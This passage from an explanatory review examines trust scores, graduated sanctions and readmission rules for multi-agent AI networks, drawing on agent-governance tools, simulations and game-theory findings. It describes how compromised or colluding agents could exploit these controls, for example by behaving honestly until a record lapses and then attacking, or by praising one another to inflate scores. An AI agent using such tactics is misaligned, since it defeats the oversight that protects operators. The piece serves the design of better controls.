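Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced a set of open-source tools for controlling agents. The toolkit scores agents from 0 to 1,000, and the announcement argued that sorting them into trusted and untrusted does not match reality. According to mosiddi's (2026) Microsoft blog post *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the score places each agent in one of four "rings", a term borrowed from the privilege levels of computer processors.

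| Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 900 or more | Anything, including changing the policies |
| 700 to 899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
| 400 to 699 | Use standard tools within its assigned task |
| Below 400 | Read data inside a sandbox |

An agent in the lowest ring can still do useful reading and earn promotion to a higher ring, unlike a sandboxed agent in AgentCap. The blog post puts new agents in this ring, but Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the same software, gives them a default score of 500, which puts them one ring higher. An operator would need to check which applies before relying on the toolkit to handle new agents.

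The score also falls if an agent does nothing. In the tutorial's example, an idle agent loses 2 points an hour. An agent that sits idle for 62 hours over a weekend drops from 500 on Friday evening to 376 on Monday morning, which puts it in the read-only ring. The rationale is that trust needs continuing proof, and an agent may indeed have changed while unobserved. But a low score can then result from either bad evidence or a lack of recent evidence, which the Beta distribution's standard deviation keeps apart. An honest agent that works once a month would be treated as suspect at the start of each job.

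The toolkit computes the main score from five measures, two of which, following policies and staying within security boundaries, count for 25% each. Good marks on the other measures can offset bad ones on these two. If the score is a weighted sum, as these percentages imply, an agent with perfect marks elsewhere could violate a security boundary every time and still score 750, enough for the second-highest ring. If it also got zero for following policies, it would score 500, and the toolkit revokes an agent's trust only below 300.

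Other mechanisms partly make up for this weakness. One restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy, but a limit that tight will also restrict some honest agents. If a detector wrongly counts 1% of an honest agent's actions as violations, the agent has about a 26% chance of exceeding the limit in any 100 actions.

Another mechanism quarantines an agent after more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or 10 refused requests in total. The quarantine ends automatically after 15 minutes. This limits the harm from a false positive, but the agent can return before anyone has found the cause. Because refusals accumulate, an honest agent that gets one refusal in every 100 calls would be quarantined after about 1,000 calls.

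The toolkit can also lower an agent's trust score when another agent it works with commits a violation. In the tutorial's example, the violator loses 50 points and an agent that works with it loses 7.5. This makes sense if the violator may have infected the other agent, but it also penalises honest agents for working with agents that their operator chose for them.

### Trust in a skill instead of an agent

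All of these designs restrict an agent as a whole. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose attaching the authority level to each skill. A sales agent could have full freedom to assess potential customers while it may only draft contract terms. Each skill has one of four levels:

- At "shadow", the agent drafts actions but never carries them out.
- At "assist", a person approves each draft before the agent acts on it.
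- At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample of its work.
- At "full", the agent acts freely and people review the records afterwards.

If the second coder in the programming team sent an unsafe instruction about network access, its network skill could drop to shadow while it continued to write ordinary functions. Shadow also avoids the problem at the bottom of AgentCap's ladder. The agent can do no direct harm, but its drafts still show how it would have behaved, provided somebody reads them.

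Under Larsen and Moghaddam's proposal, an automatic controller may lower a skill's level after a severe decline in performance, but only a person may raise it. An agent therefore can't regain authority just by accumulating easy successes. The rule could also leave many honest agents restricted for longer than necessary, because a single failure can trigger a demotion in seconds while every promotion must wait for a person. Larsen and Moghaddam don't specify how ordinary successes and failures should affect a skill's level, and they have not tested the proposal.

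The designs are at very different stages, and none of them comes with published evidence on whether its intermediate steps reduce harm in practice.

| Design | What lowers authority | Way back | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | A falling trust score | Normal outcomes, but none from the sandbox | Prototype, tested on benchmarks |
| AEGIS | The severity of a violation | None described | Prototype, tested for detection |
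| Beyond Zero | Risky behaviour and failed challenges | Passing a challenge, or a decision by the security team | Google is deploying it |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | A falling score, too many violations or unusual activity | Good outcomes; quarantine ends after 15 minutes | Released software, in public preview in April 2026 |
| Trust per skill | A severe decline in one skill | A person's decision | Untested proposal |

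### Falling fast and climbing slowly

Most of these ladders let agents fall faster than they climb. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested this principle in a simulation. Their policy, TRAP, first combines three measurements between 0 and 1 into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

There are six authority levels, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at readiness scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. An agent with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20 has a readiness of 0.535, which corresponds to level 3. After each new reading, TRAP applies the following rule:

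- If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, the agent drops at once to the level that its new readiness supports.
- If readiness has been at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of its current level for three readings in a row, the agent rises one level.
- Otherwise, its level stays the same.

Shihab and colleagues compared this with a symmetric rule that also requires three readings before lowering an agent by one level, and counts only readings more than 0.05 below the level's lower boundary. They ran both rules on the same 100 artificial sequences of 100 readings each. In each sequence, trust and stability fell suddenly at reading 40 while risk rose, and conditions began to improve at reading 60.

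TRAP restricted every agent immediately, while the symmetric rule needed two more readings to do so. TRAP also began restoring authority sooner, after an average of 10.7 readings compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule.

TRAP's faster recovery almost certainly comes from having moved some agents to a lower level, where the next step up is easier, because both rules use the same test for raising an agent. Suppose an agent at level 3 falls to a readiness of 0.32. TRAP puts it at level 1, where it needs 0.40 to rise again. The symmetric rule leaves it at level 2, because 0.32 is within the 0.05 margin, and from there it needs 0.55. This would explain why TRAP restored authority earlier in only 34 of the 99 sequences in which both rules restored it, and at the same time in the other 65. The measurement covers only the first step up, so it doesn't show that agents regained their old level sooner.

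The main problem with TRAP appeared when Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over several readings. The table gives the average number of readings in which an agent held more authority than its readiness supported, out of the 20 between the start of the decline and the start of the recovery.

| Decline spread over | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 readings | 18.9 | 10.1 |
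| 10 readings | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 readings | 15.9 | 9.9 |

TRAP lowers an agent's level only when readiness falls by more than 0.10 in one step. The total decline averaged about 0.31, so spreading it over ten readings produces steps of roughly 0.03, too small to trigger a restriction however low readiness eventually falls. TRAP therefore never lowered an agent's level when the decline took 10 or 20 readings, and it did no better than a policy that never changes anyone's level. Its figure improves for the slowest decline only because readiness takes longer to fall below what the agent's level requires.

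A gradual decline could come from an attacker slowly increasing its attacks or from an honest agent whose tools are failing one by one. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that demotes an agent when its readiness stays below its current level, but they did not test it. AgentCap doesn't have this weakness, because each anomaly lowers the agent's score and the restrictions depend on how low the score is, however slowly it fell.

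TRAP's rule can also keep identical agents at different levels for a long time. At a steady readiness of 0.536, an agent already at level 3 stays there, while an agent at level 0 rises to level 2 after six readings and then stops, because entering level 3 requires 0.55. No agent can climb to the top level, because entering it requires a readiness of 0.85 and the formula produces at most 0.80, even with perfect trust and stability and no risk. An agent that started at the top and lost a level by mistake could therefore never return.

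The simulation had no real agents, and its levels weren't tied to real permissions. It is good evidence of how the rule behaves, but it can't show how much harm the rule would prevent in a working network.

### Judging the agent or judging the action

A more basic objection to these ladders is that permission should depend on the requested action, not the agent's reputation. If the second coder has a perfect record and then takes in a hostile instruction, its score is still perfect when it becomes dangerous. A network that checks whether each action is acceptable can stop the first unsafe command, and it lets an honest agent with a poor score continue harmless work.

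*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that examines each action before it runs, then allows it, issues a warning, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Fixed rules handle commands that look dangerous, such as one that deletes an entire file system. Other actions look the same whether or not they are harmful. For example, a program may contact an outside server to report its performance or to send it stolen data, and an engineer and a thief may use the same command to read a password.

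Yang tested fixed rules on a realistic set of actions that had not been used to write them. The rules judged 48% of the actions correctly, and adding rules written for cloud systems raised this to 56%. The improvement came entirely from actions with a recognisable dangerous pattern. Accuracy did not change in the categories where the correct judgement depended entirely on intent. Language models acting as judges reached about 84% to 85% accuracy and almost never blocked harmless actions.

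In a separate simulation with 45,000 actions, the full system blocked no harmless action outright, partly because its design lets a judge's suspicion lead to a warning or a human review at most. The tests used prepared examples and replayed actions, so they don't show how well the system would work with live agents.

Even the best judges were wrong about roughly one action in seven, so an agent's history can help decide doubtful cases. Suppose a judge flags half of all harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so that a flag multiplies the odds of harm by ten. A flagged request then has a 1% chance of being harmful if it comes from an agent with one harmful request in 1,000, and a 34% chance if it comes from an agent with one in 20. A network could reasonably allow the first agent's flagged request and send the second's to a person. History also helps against attacks made up of many small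 actions that each look harmless alone.

AgentCap combines the two approaches by requiring a request to pass every check. The agent's trust score must be high enough, and the action must fit a permitted purpose, follow any required earlier steps and avoid forbidden combinations of permissions. AgentCap also checks the source of sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment. If the recipient appears only in an untrusted document, AgentCap refuses the payment even if the agent has a perfect score.

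By contrast, a sample policy in Microsoft's tutorial admits every agent scoring 900 or more before it considers any other rule. An attacker who took over such an agent would inherit the exemption. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge a related gap in their proposal. Their system checks whether an agent may use a skill, but not what the agent does with it, so a skill at the full level could still send a payment to the wrong recipient.

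The best evidence for combining the two approaches doesn't isolate the effect of trust scores. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks, AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 33% to zero for agents running on GPT-5.4, and from 46% to 5% for agents on the older GPT-4o. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested several of the action checks in separate scenarios, but they didn't compare benchmark results with and without the trust score, so the checks on individual actions may account for the whole improvement.

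Those checks also lowered the completion rate on tasks without an attack, by 7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3 with GPT-4o, partly because AgentCap sometimes refuses legitimate calls. Every such refusal then lowers the agent's trust score, so an honest agent can lose trust because of AgentCap's mistakes. A network could limit this by counting only refusals that point to an attack, such as a refused payment to a recipient taken from an untrusted document, and ignoring those that an honest agent causes by doing things in the wrong order.

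## Do graded sanctions sustain cooperation better than expulsion?

A restriction limits the harm a suspect agent can do while it lasts. It may also deter misbehaviour, because an agent that expects to lose permissions or partners has a reason to follow the rules. Economists and biologists have studied deterrence for decades, mostly in people and simple computer strategies. Their standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

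Two players play a game of many rounds. In each round, a player can cooperate, which takes 1 point from its own score and adds 2 to the other player's, or defect, which changes neither score. Each player gains 1 point per round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. In any single round, a player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Cooperating therefore benefits a player only if defecting now would reduce the help it receives later.

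The harshest strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until the first defection and then never again. It is the two-player equivalent of expulsion. Grim trigger works well if nobody makes mistakes, but suppose two players both use it and each accidentally defects in 5% of rounds. The chance that both act as intended in a given round is about 90% (0.95²), and the chance that they do so for 20 rounds in a row is about 13% (0.9025²⁰). About 87% of pairs would therefore stop cooperating for good within 20 rounds because of an accidental defection.

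If players end cooperation only after two bad rounds in a row, about 85% of pairs are still cooperating after 20 rounds, even though the punishment is as final as before.

Another option is to punish briefly. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so each punishment lasts one round. However, one mistake can make the two players take turns retaliating. If accidents also turn some intended defections into cooperation, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in half of all rounds in the long run, however rare the accidents are. A generous version forgives some defections at random. If it forgives one in three and players err in 5% of rounds, long-run cooperation rises to 87.5%, close to the 95% maximum at this error rate.

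### Why some punishment has to remain

A player that forgives everything invites cheating. Against generous tit-for-tat, a defection saves the cost of cooperating, c, and lowers the chance of receiving the benefit b in the next round by 1 − g, where g is the share of defections forgiven. If we ignore mistakes and value all rounds equally, cheating doesn't pay as long as

b/c > 1/(1 − g)

With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, a player can safely forgive up to half of all defections. It can safely forgive 90% only if the benefit is more than ten times the cost.

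*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) finds a similar trade-off when reputation and help both vary on a continuous scale. Cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio if conduct has little effect on reputations, or if reputations have little effect on how much players help. A trust score therefore deters misbehaviour only if bad conduct lowers it noticeably and a lower score has noticeable consequences.

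Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied punishment in cartels, where firms agree to restrict their output but see only the market price. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand is weak. In their model, the firms respond to a low price by competing fiercely for a fixed period, then cooperate again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so only weak demand triggers these price wars. The firms still have to punish low prices, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored them.

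The same idea applies to the two players with a 5% error rate. Suppose that after any defection, both players defect for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperating. A player that cheats saves 0.9 points on average, because its moves sometimes go wrong, and raises the chance of triggering the punishment from about 10% to 95%. The table shows how much the cheat loses from the punishment and how much cooperation remains.

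| Length of punishment | Expected loss from cheating once | Does cheating pay? | Rounds spent in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes | 100%, if nobody cheats |
| 1 round | 0.70 points | Yes | 91% |
| 2 rounds | 1.29 points | No | 84% |
| 5 rounds | 2.59 points | No | 67% |
| 10 rounds | 3.90 points | No | 51% |

Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating here, and longer punishment only loses cooperation. One round would be enough if the benefit of cooperation were larger. The best sanction in this model is the mildest one that makes cheating unprofitable, and finding it requires an estimate of how much an agent would gain by cheating.

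### What people do when their partners make mistakes

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people handle accidental defections. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and most games lasted about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one.

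The table gives results for the last four games of each session when the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost. "Lenient" is the share of players who kept cooperating after their partner's first defection, and "forgiving" is the share who went back to cooperating after starting to punish.

| Moves reversed by accident | Cooperation | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
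| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

When errors were possible, people were more tolerant, and many said afterwards that they had taken the first defection for an error. At the lower error rate, they cooperated about as much as people who faced no errors, but at the higher rate, tolerance couldn't fully make up for the errors.

Tolerance also depended on the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, no cooperative strategy was stable, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds. At this ratio, always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most. With ratios of 2 or more, cooperation rose to between 49% and 61% at the same error rate, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

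Tit-for-two-tats, a popular lenient strategy, punishes only after two defections in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that it was never an equilibrium in their games, meaning that a player who faces it can do better by playing a different strategy. The simplest exploiter defects every other round and so is never punished. In the game where cooperating costs 2 points and gives the partner 8, ignoring accidents, the exploiter averages 7 points per round and its partner 2, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 6.

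By contrast, a lenient form of grim trigger was an equilibrium in that game. It overlooks a single bad round but stops cooperating forever after two in a row. This result favours ending cooperation permanently over forgiving indefinitely, provided it doesn't end at the first offence.

FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in 2016, as successful. But the experiment's players couldn't replace a bad partner during a game, so ending cooperation left both with almost nothing. A network that can quickly substitute another agent loses less by expelling one.

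### Reputations with more than two grades

In larger groups, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. Cooperation can then rest on reputation, because agents who help others receive help from third parties. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. It needs a rule, called a norm, that determines how observers judge each action and whom they should help.

Earlier researchers identified eight successful norms, known as the "leading eight", for groups in which everyone is either good or bad and all members agree on who is which. Under these norms, a good member can punish a bad one by refusing to help it, without losing its own good reputation.

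When members form their own opinions from imperfect observations, a single mistake can split a group into camps that regard each other as bad, even though all its members follow the same norm. If the tester wrongly concludes that the planner is bad and the reviewer then helps the planner, some norms lead the tester to mark the reviewer down too. The tester then refuses to help the reviewer, and everyone who thinks well of the reviewer marks the tester down.

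*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani et al., 2023) examines whether finer reputations prevent this. In its model, each player privately keeps a score for every other player, from −5 to 5 in the main version. The score rises by one when the observer judges an action good and falls by one when the observer judges it bad. Players treat anyone with a score of 0 or more as good. A player with the top score can therefore make five mistakes in a row and still count as good, whereas with only two grades, a player counts as bad after a single mistake.

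The response remains all or nothing, because a player either helps another or doesn't, so the model tests graded assessment on its own.

In the simulations, 50 players could follow one of the leading eight norms, always help or always defect, and they tended to copy whoever earned more. Observers saw 90% of actions and misread 5% of those they saw. Helping took 1 point from the helper and gave the recipient 5. Three of the norms became dominant, each used more than 80% of the time, and cooperation reached almost 90%. It stayed above 80% even when observers misread one action in ten. A fourth norm, which had produced no cooperation with two grades, also did well, though it was more sensitive to errors.

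The other four norms mostly failed despite the finer scores, because under them a bad player can earn a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player. Extra grades can average out random errors, but they don't fix a rule that rewards the wrong behaviour. An equivalent rule in a network of agents would let two suspects restore their trust scores by refusing each other's requests.

Schmid and colleagues found that the successful norms produced the most cooperation with fewer than the eleven grades used in the main version of their model, because a long scale also protects defectors for longer. For one norm, moving from two grades to three reduced the share of time players used it from 89% to 46%. Moving the cut-off within a wide range made little difference, but a cut-off near the bottom of the scale, which gives good reputations a very large buffer, reduced cooperation.

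Under two norms, if everybody began with a bad reputation, nobody could earn a good one, because there was no good player to help. A network that treats all newcomers as untrustworthy could run into the same problem when it starts up.

The results are limited because players could choose among only three strategies at a time, everyone used the same scale, and the defectors never changed their tactics to suit the scoring rule. Private disagreement also disappears if all agents consult one shared record, so finer grades are likely to help most when each agent keeps its own scores. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies all the stable norms for groups with public assessments, including groups whose members make mistakes.

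### When agents serve only the most trusted

In *Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion under Virtual Anonymity*, Konorski (2016) analyses the response instead of the assessment. In the model, a central program collects reports from software agents and calculates each one's trust score. Agents can't choose their partners but can decide how much service to provide. Dishonest agents provide too little and understate what they received from others.

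If honest agents ignore trust scores and treat everyone equally well, dishonest agents can reach the same scores as honest ones. Honest agents therefore need to respond to low trust in some way. As long as the dishonest agents are a minority and don't cooperate with one another, honest agents can keep their own scores at least as high as the dishonest agents' scores by giving full service to fully trusted partners.

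A very strict response is dangerous when dishonest agents collude. By praising one another and giving everyone else bad reports, they can always overtake the honest agents' scores. If honest agents serve only those with the highest scores, they then stop serving one another. Each refusal leads to a worse report, which lowers the honest agents' scores further, possibly to zero. A milder rule doesn't stop colluders from gaining the higher scores, but it can keep honest agents from refusing one another and driving their own scores down further.

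### Ostrom's principle and what the field evidence shows

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied sanctions in real communities that share a resource such as a pasture or an irrigation system. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight design principles found in long-lasting institutions of this kind. The fifth is graduated sanctioning, in which penalties grow with the number or seriousness of a member's offences. She later stressed that the first penalties matter because they are forgiving. Game theorists had tended to assume that a self-governing commons would need something like grim trigger.

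Graduated sanctions are workable, since long-lasting institutions have used them. This doesn't establish that the sanctions caused the institutions' success, because the same institutions usually had other helpful features, such as clear boundaries and rules that members could change. Ostrom called her list of such institutions' shared features speculative.

De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, checked Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions against the written rules of 24 historical commons (10 Dutch, 7 English and 7 Spanish). Each had lasted at least 180 years, and some had records spanning more than 600 years. They found graduated sanctions less important than Ostrom had suggested. Communities used them mainly against immediate threats to the resource. Those that could govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind, and largely to protect their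 most vulnerable resources.

One possible reason is the effort and expense of enforcement, since somebody has to impose a penalty, remind the offender to pay and perhaps go to court. De Moor and colleagues also describe differentiated sanctions, which vary with the circumstances of the offence or the status of the offender rather than the number of offences. A network could likewise penalise an agent more severely for leaking a password than for producing a badly formatted file, even if both were first offences.

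All 24 commons survived for a long time, so the comparison leaves out any that collapsed early, which might have had different rules. The archives also record only formal sanctions, so they don't include informal warnings from neighbours, which may well have been the first step in many places.

### Strict rules among neighbours, graduated ones among strangers

Whether strict or graduated punishment works better may depend on how often the same agents meet. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) simulated 2,500 individuals who, in groups of four, each contributed between 0 and 1 to a common pool. Individuals could also give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Under strict punishment, anyone below the punisher's threshold received nearly the full penalty and anyone above it almost none. Under graduated punishment, the penalty shrank smoothly as the contribution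 increased.

Individuals with low scores were more likely to die, and the offspring of others took their places. After a million generations, averaged over 50 runs, strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment when individuals always met the same neighbours, but less when they met random partners. Without punishment, average contributions stayed at 0.06 among neighbours and 0.04 among random partners. Contributions also stayed low when the penalty hardly depended on what the other individual had contributed.

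When agents keep the same neighbours, a clear threshold gives everyone a strong reason to keep their contributions just above it, and the threshold and contributions rise together. Among strangers, thresholds differ from one encounter to the next. A strict punisher then often gives up the full amount of payoff that punishment requires to punish someone it may never meet again, while a graduated punisher gives up less when punishing those who contribute nearly enough.

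This is the clearest result in favour of strict rules, and a fixed team of agents resembles a group of neighbours. But part of the effect comes from evolution. When punishment kills a neighbour, the punisher's offspring may take over the empty place, which helps punishment spread. A software team doesn't work this way unless its designers build in a similar mechanism. The simulated penalties were also fines based on the size of a shortfall. They didn't increase with repeated offences, and nobody was expelled, so the model tests only one part of Ostrom's principle.

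### Experiments with fines and expulsion

Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, used a laboratory game about a shared resource to compare strict sanctions with graduated ones, which grow with an offender's history. They also compared sanctions the experimenters imposed with sanctions the participants chose. Graduated sanctions supported cooperation better than strict ones in the long term. The evidence that chosen sanctions work better than imposed ones was only partial.

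This experiment directly compares graduated and strict sanctions, which the field studies can't do. It doesn't show that graduated sanctions work better than expulsion, because a strict sanction can leave the offender in the group.

The threat of expulsion can also be very effective. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let group members vote to expel others in a public goods experiment, where everyone benefits from contributions to a common fund. Members raised their contributions almost to the maximum to avoid expulsion, well above the level in groups that couldn't expel anyone. However, this comparison doesn't show whether a milder threat would have worked as well.

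Other evidence supports having some form of sanction. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a seven-laboratory replication of a 2006 experiment, in which 84 participants in one laboratory could join a group with or without the power to reward and punish one another. The results met every criterion for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. Most participants joined the groups with sanctions, where they cooperated more and earned more on average. The results in the other two laboratories were weaker but in the same direction.

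Members who can punish one another may punish the wrong people. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* (2022) reviews a long dispute about whether punishment helps at all. It discusses a model by Rand and Nowak in which players can also punish those who cooperate, and punishment then no longer increases cooperation. In the coding team, a malicious agent with the power to sanction others could sanction the reviewer who keeps finding its mistakes.

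### When an agent does not respond to the sanction

All these findings depend on behaviour changing in response to rewards and penalties. People can foresee a penalty and avoid it. Simulated players copy strategies that earn more, or die if theirs earn too little. A language-model agent doesn't automatically adapt in any of these ways. Losing a permission doesn't alter the underlying model, and the agent may have no information about why the permission was removed.

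A sanction can deter such an agent only if the model receives information about the penalty and its training or instructions lead it to avoid that penalty. The agent must also be able to control the behaviour being penalised. A warning won't repair a faulty tool, and an infected agent may keep following the hostile text in its memory. When DynaTrust replaces an isolated agent with a clean copy, it also removes anything the agent could have learned from being isolated.

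The threat of sanctions may still influence the people behind the agent. If a company earns money from an agent's work, restricting the agent gives the company a reason to fix it. But an attacker who can easily register a new agent has little reason to fear losing the old one.

If an agent doesn't respond to sanctions, a sanction only helps by blocking harm while it is in force. To illustrate this, suppose an attacker misbehaves whenever it is allowed to work, and an honest agent makes a mistake in every twentieth round it works. The network detects every offence but can't tell an attack from a mistake. The table compares four rules over 1,000 rounds.

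| Rule | Attacks carried out | Rounds worked by the honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion after the first offence | 1 | 20 |
| Two-round suspension for each offence | 334 | 910 |
| Suspension of 1 round, then 2, 4, 8 and so on | 10 | 200 |
| The same, but back to 1 round after 10 clean rounds of work | 10 | 953 |

The two-round suspension was enough to deter a calculating player, but it does very little against this attacker, which returns every third round and attacks again. Doubling the suspension stops the attacker almost as well as expulsion does. But if the honest agent has no way to clear its record, it also spends most of its time suspended, because its rare mistakes add up.

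Letting the record lapse after ten clean rounds solves that problem as long as the attacker doesn't adapt to the rule. An attacker that knows the rule can work honestly for ten rounds, attack once, serve a one-round suspension and repeat. It would attack 83 times in 1,000 rounds, about eight times as often as before.

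## How does a suspected agent regain trust?

A suspended agent can clear its record with good work once the suspension ends. A permanently excluded agent does no work, so it can't show that it has improved or that it was honest all along. It therefore can't correct a wrongful exclusion, whereas a malicious agent that the network wrongly keeps will usually reveal itself eventually. Buchegger and Le Boudec describe this problem for wireless devices in *Self-Policing Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks by Reputation Systems* and treat a rule for return as one of the main parts of a reputation system.

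Without such a rule, even rare mistakes add up. If an honest agent has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly excluded in each hour of work, 63% of honest agents will be excluded after 1,000 hours and 95% after 3,000. If every exclusion ends after a day, only about 2% of honest agents are excluded at any time.

| Way back | What has to happen first | New evidence about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Old bad outcomes lose enough weight | None |
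| Fixed time-out | A set period passes | None |
| Supervised trial | The agent completes test tasks | Yes |
| Human review | A person examines the case | Sometimes, but mostly a closer look at old evidence |
| Repair or replacement | An operator or a program changes the agent | Only if someone tests the result |

### Waiting for time to pass

Buchegger and Le Boudec designed CONFIDANT so that old observations gradually lose weight. Each device multiplies its totals of good and bad outcomes for a neighbour by a forgetting factor (0.99 in their simulations) after every observation, and also at regular intervals when there is nothing to observe. Buchegger and Le Boudec expect an isolated device's rating to become tolerable again eventually, even if no other device observes it.

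This works only if part of the score doesn't fade. In the formula as Buchegger and Le Boudec print it, the factor shrinks both totals by the same proportion, so their ratio, and therefore the rating, would never change. If the two imaginary outcomes in the Beta score keep their full weight, the score drifts back towards 0.5 but no higher, so a network with a cut-off above 0.5 would never readmit an agent this way.

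If the same cut-off governs exclusion and re-entry, forgetting can also lead to an agent being readmitted far too quickly. Suppose the forgetting factor is 0.9, the cut-off is 0.3 and an agent with a long perfect record turns bad. The network excludes it after 13 bad outcomes, when its score is 0.295. Two idle periods then lift the score back above 0.3. If the network required a score of 0.45 for re-entry, the agent would have to wait 29 periods. As a related safeguard, CONFIDANT keeps a record of devices that have misbehaved and allows them less misbehaviour the next time.

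Sen points out another reason why exclusion in CONFIDANT is seldom complete. Each device keeps its own ratings, and these differ, so some neighbours will probably keep working with a suspect. The suspect can then earn back its reputation through good behaviour. A network with one central score for each agent lacks this advantage.

OCEAN readmits a suspect after a fixed time-out. When a neighbour's rating falls below a cut-off, a device puts that neighbour on a list to avoid and rejects its packets until the time-out ends. Sen warns that the suspect's return can be abrupt if several devices started their timers at about the same time.

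A time-out makes sense for problems that tend to clear up on their own, such as a congested radio channel or an exhausted usage quota, but it doesn't help distinguish an honest agent from a malicious one. In the earlier auditor example, an agent with two flags had a 25% probability of being malicious. If nothing about the agent has changed, that probability is still 25% after a day of exclusion.

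OCEAN treats selfish devices differently from those that agree to forward packets and then drop them. *Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad hoc Networks* explains that it uses simple economic methods against selfishness, which are not guaranteed to be fair. According to Sen, a neighbour earns "chips" by forwarding packets and loses them by asking others to forward its own. If a neighbour's count falls too low, the device keeping the count drops that neighbour's packets. The neighbour can still forward packets for others and so earn enough chips to have its own forwarded again.

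In CORE, an isolated device should in principle return once it behaves well, but it has no opportunity to show good behaviour. Sen concludes that it can recover only when enough newcomers arrive who have had no bad experience with it. A fixed team of five agents has no newcomers, so exclusion would be permanent. CORE also gives older behaviour more weight than recent behaviour. This protects a reliable device from exclusion over a few errors, but it would also slow the recovery of a device that improved after a long bad record.

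Marti, Giuli and colleagues tested a version of Pathrater that gave suspected devices no way to regain trust. Their paper, *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, proposes raising bad ratings slowly or resetting them after a long time-out, but they left this out of their simulations because each run lasted only 200 seconds. Pathrater gives a suspect a rating of −100, while normal ratings lie between 0 and 0.8. Ratings rise by 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, but only for devices on routes in use, and Pathrater avoids routes that contain a suspect. Even if a suspect's rating did rise at this rate, it would take more than half an hour to reach zero.

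In simulations by Marti and colleagues, Watchdog made an average of about 111 false reports per run when all 50 devices behaved well and moved constantly. These reports hardly affected how many packets arrived. Many of the accused devices were probably at the edge of radio range or in areas with frequent collisions, so avoiding them was sensible anyway. Pathrater also continued to deliver the suspects' own packets. Wrongful exclusion does little damage in a network with many alternative routes, but a coding team with only one tester has no replacement if that tester is excluded.

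### Letting offences lapse before they lead to exclusion

A network can also forgive earlier, by letting each offence expire before enough accumulate. Edenhofer, Stifter and colleagues tested this in a 2016 simulation of 100 agents that lent one another computing power (*Comparison of Surveillance Strategies to Identify Undesirable Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems*). Seventy agents accepted every job, while the other 30, which were "sloppy", accepted between 50% and 90%.

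A manager could watch only some of the agents at a time, usually 10% or 30%. It recorded their incidents, which in practice were probably refused jobs. In most runs, an agent was excluded once it had three incidents on its record. Each incident expired after 250 to 10,000 time steps. Excluded agents could not rejoin the same group for the rest of the 200,000 steps.

When incidents expired after 250 steps, the manager excluded almost no agents. Exclusions increased with longer expiry periods, up to about 5,000 steps. Beyond that, little changed because hardly any sloppy agents were left. If the manager tolerated more incidents, it also had to remember them for longer.

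The two settings depend on each other because the manager sees only a fraction of the agents' actions. Suppose it catches an agent once every 2,000 steps on average. The chance that it catches the agent twice more before the first incident expires is below 1% if the period is 250 steps, 9% if it is 1,000 and 71% if it is 5,000. A "three strikes" rule can therefore be harsh or have almost no effect, depending on how long a strike counts and how often the manager is watching.

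The simulation doesn't show how forgiving a network should be. Edenhofer and colleagues judged each setting by how many agents it excluded and how quickly, and a stricter rule can only look better by that standard. They did not measure wrongful exclusions, or the work lost by excluding an agent that accepts 90% of its jobs. They call the expiry period "forgiveness", which is confusing because a higher value makes the network less forgiving.

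In some runs with several groups, an agent excluded from one could join another. Its reputation carried over to the new group, but accusations against it did not. Managers that chose whom to watch by reputation found sloppy agents considerably faster than those that relied on accusations. A fresh start helps an agent that the network misjudged, but if the agent has a real problem, the next group has to discover it from scratch.

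### Trials and human review

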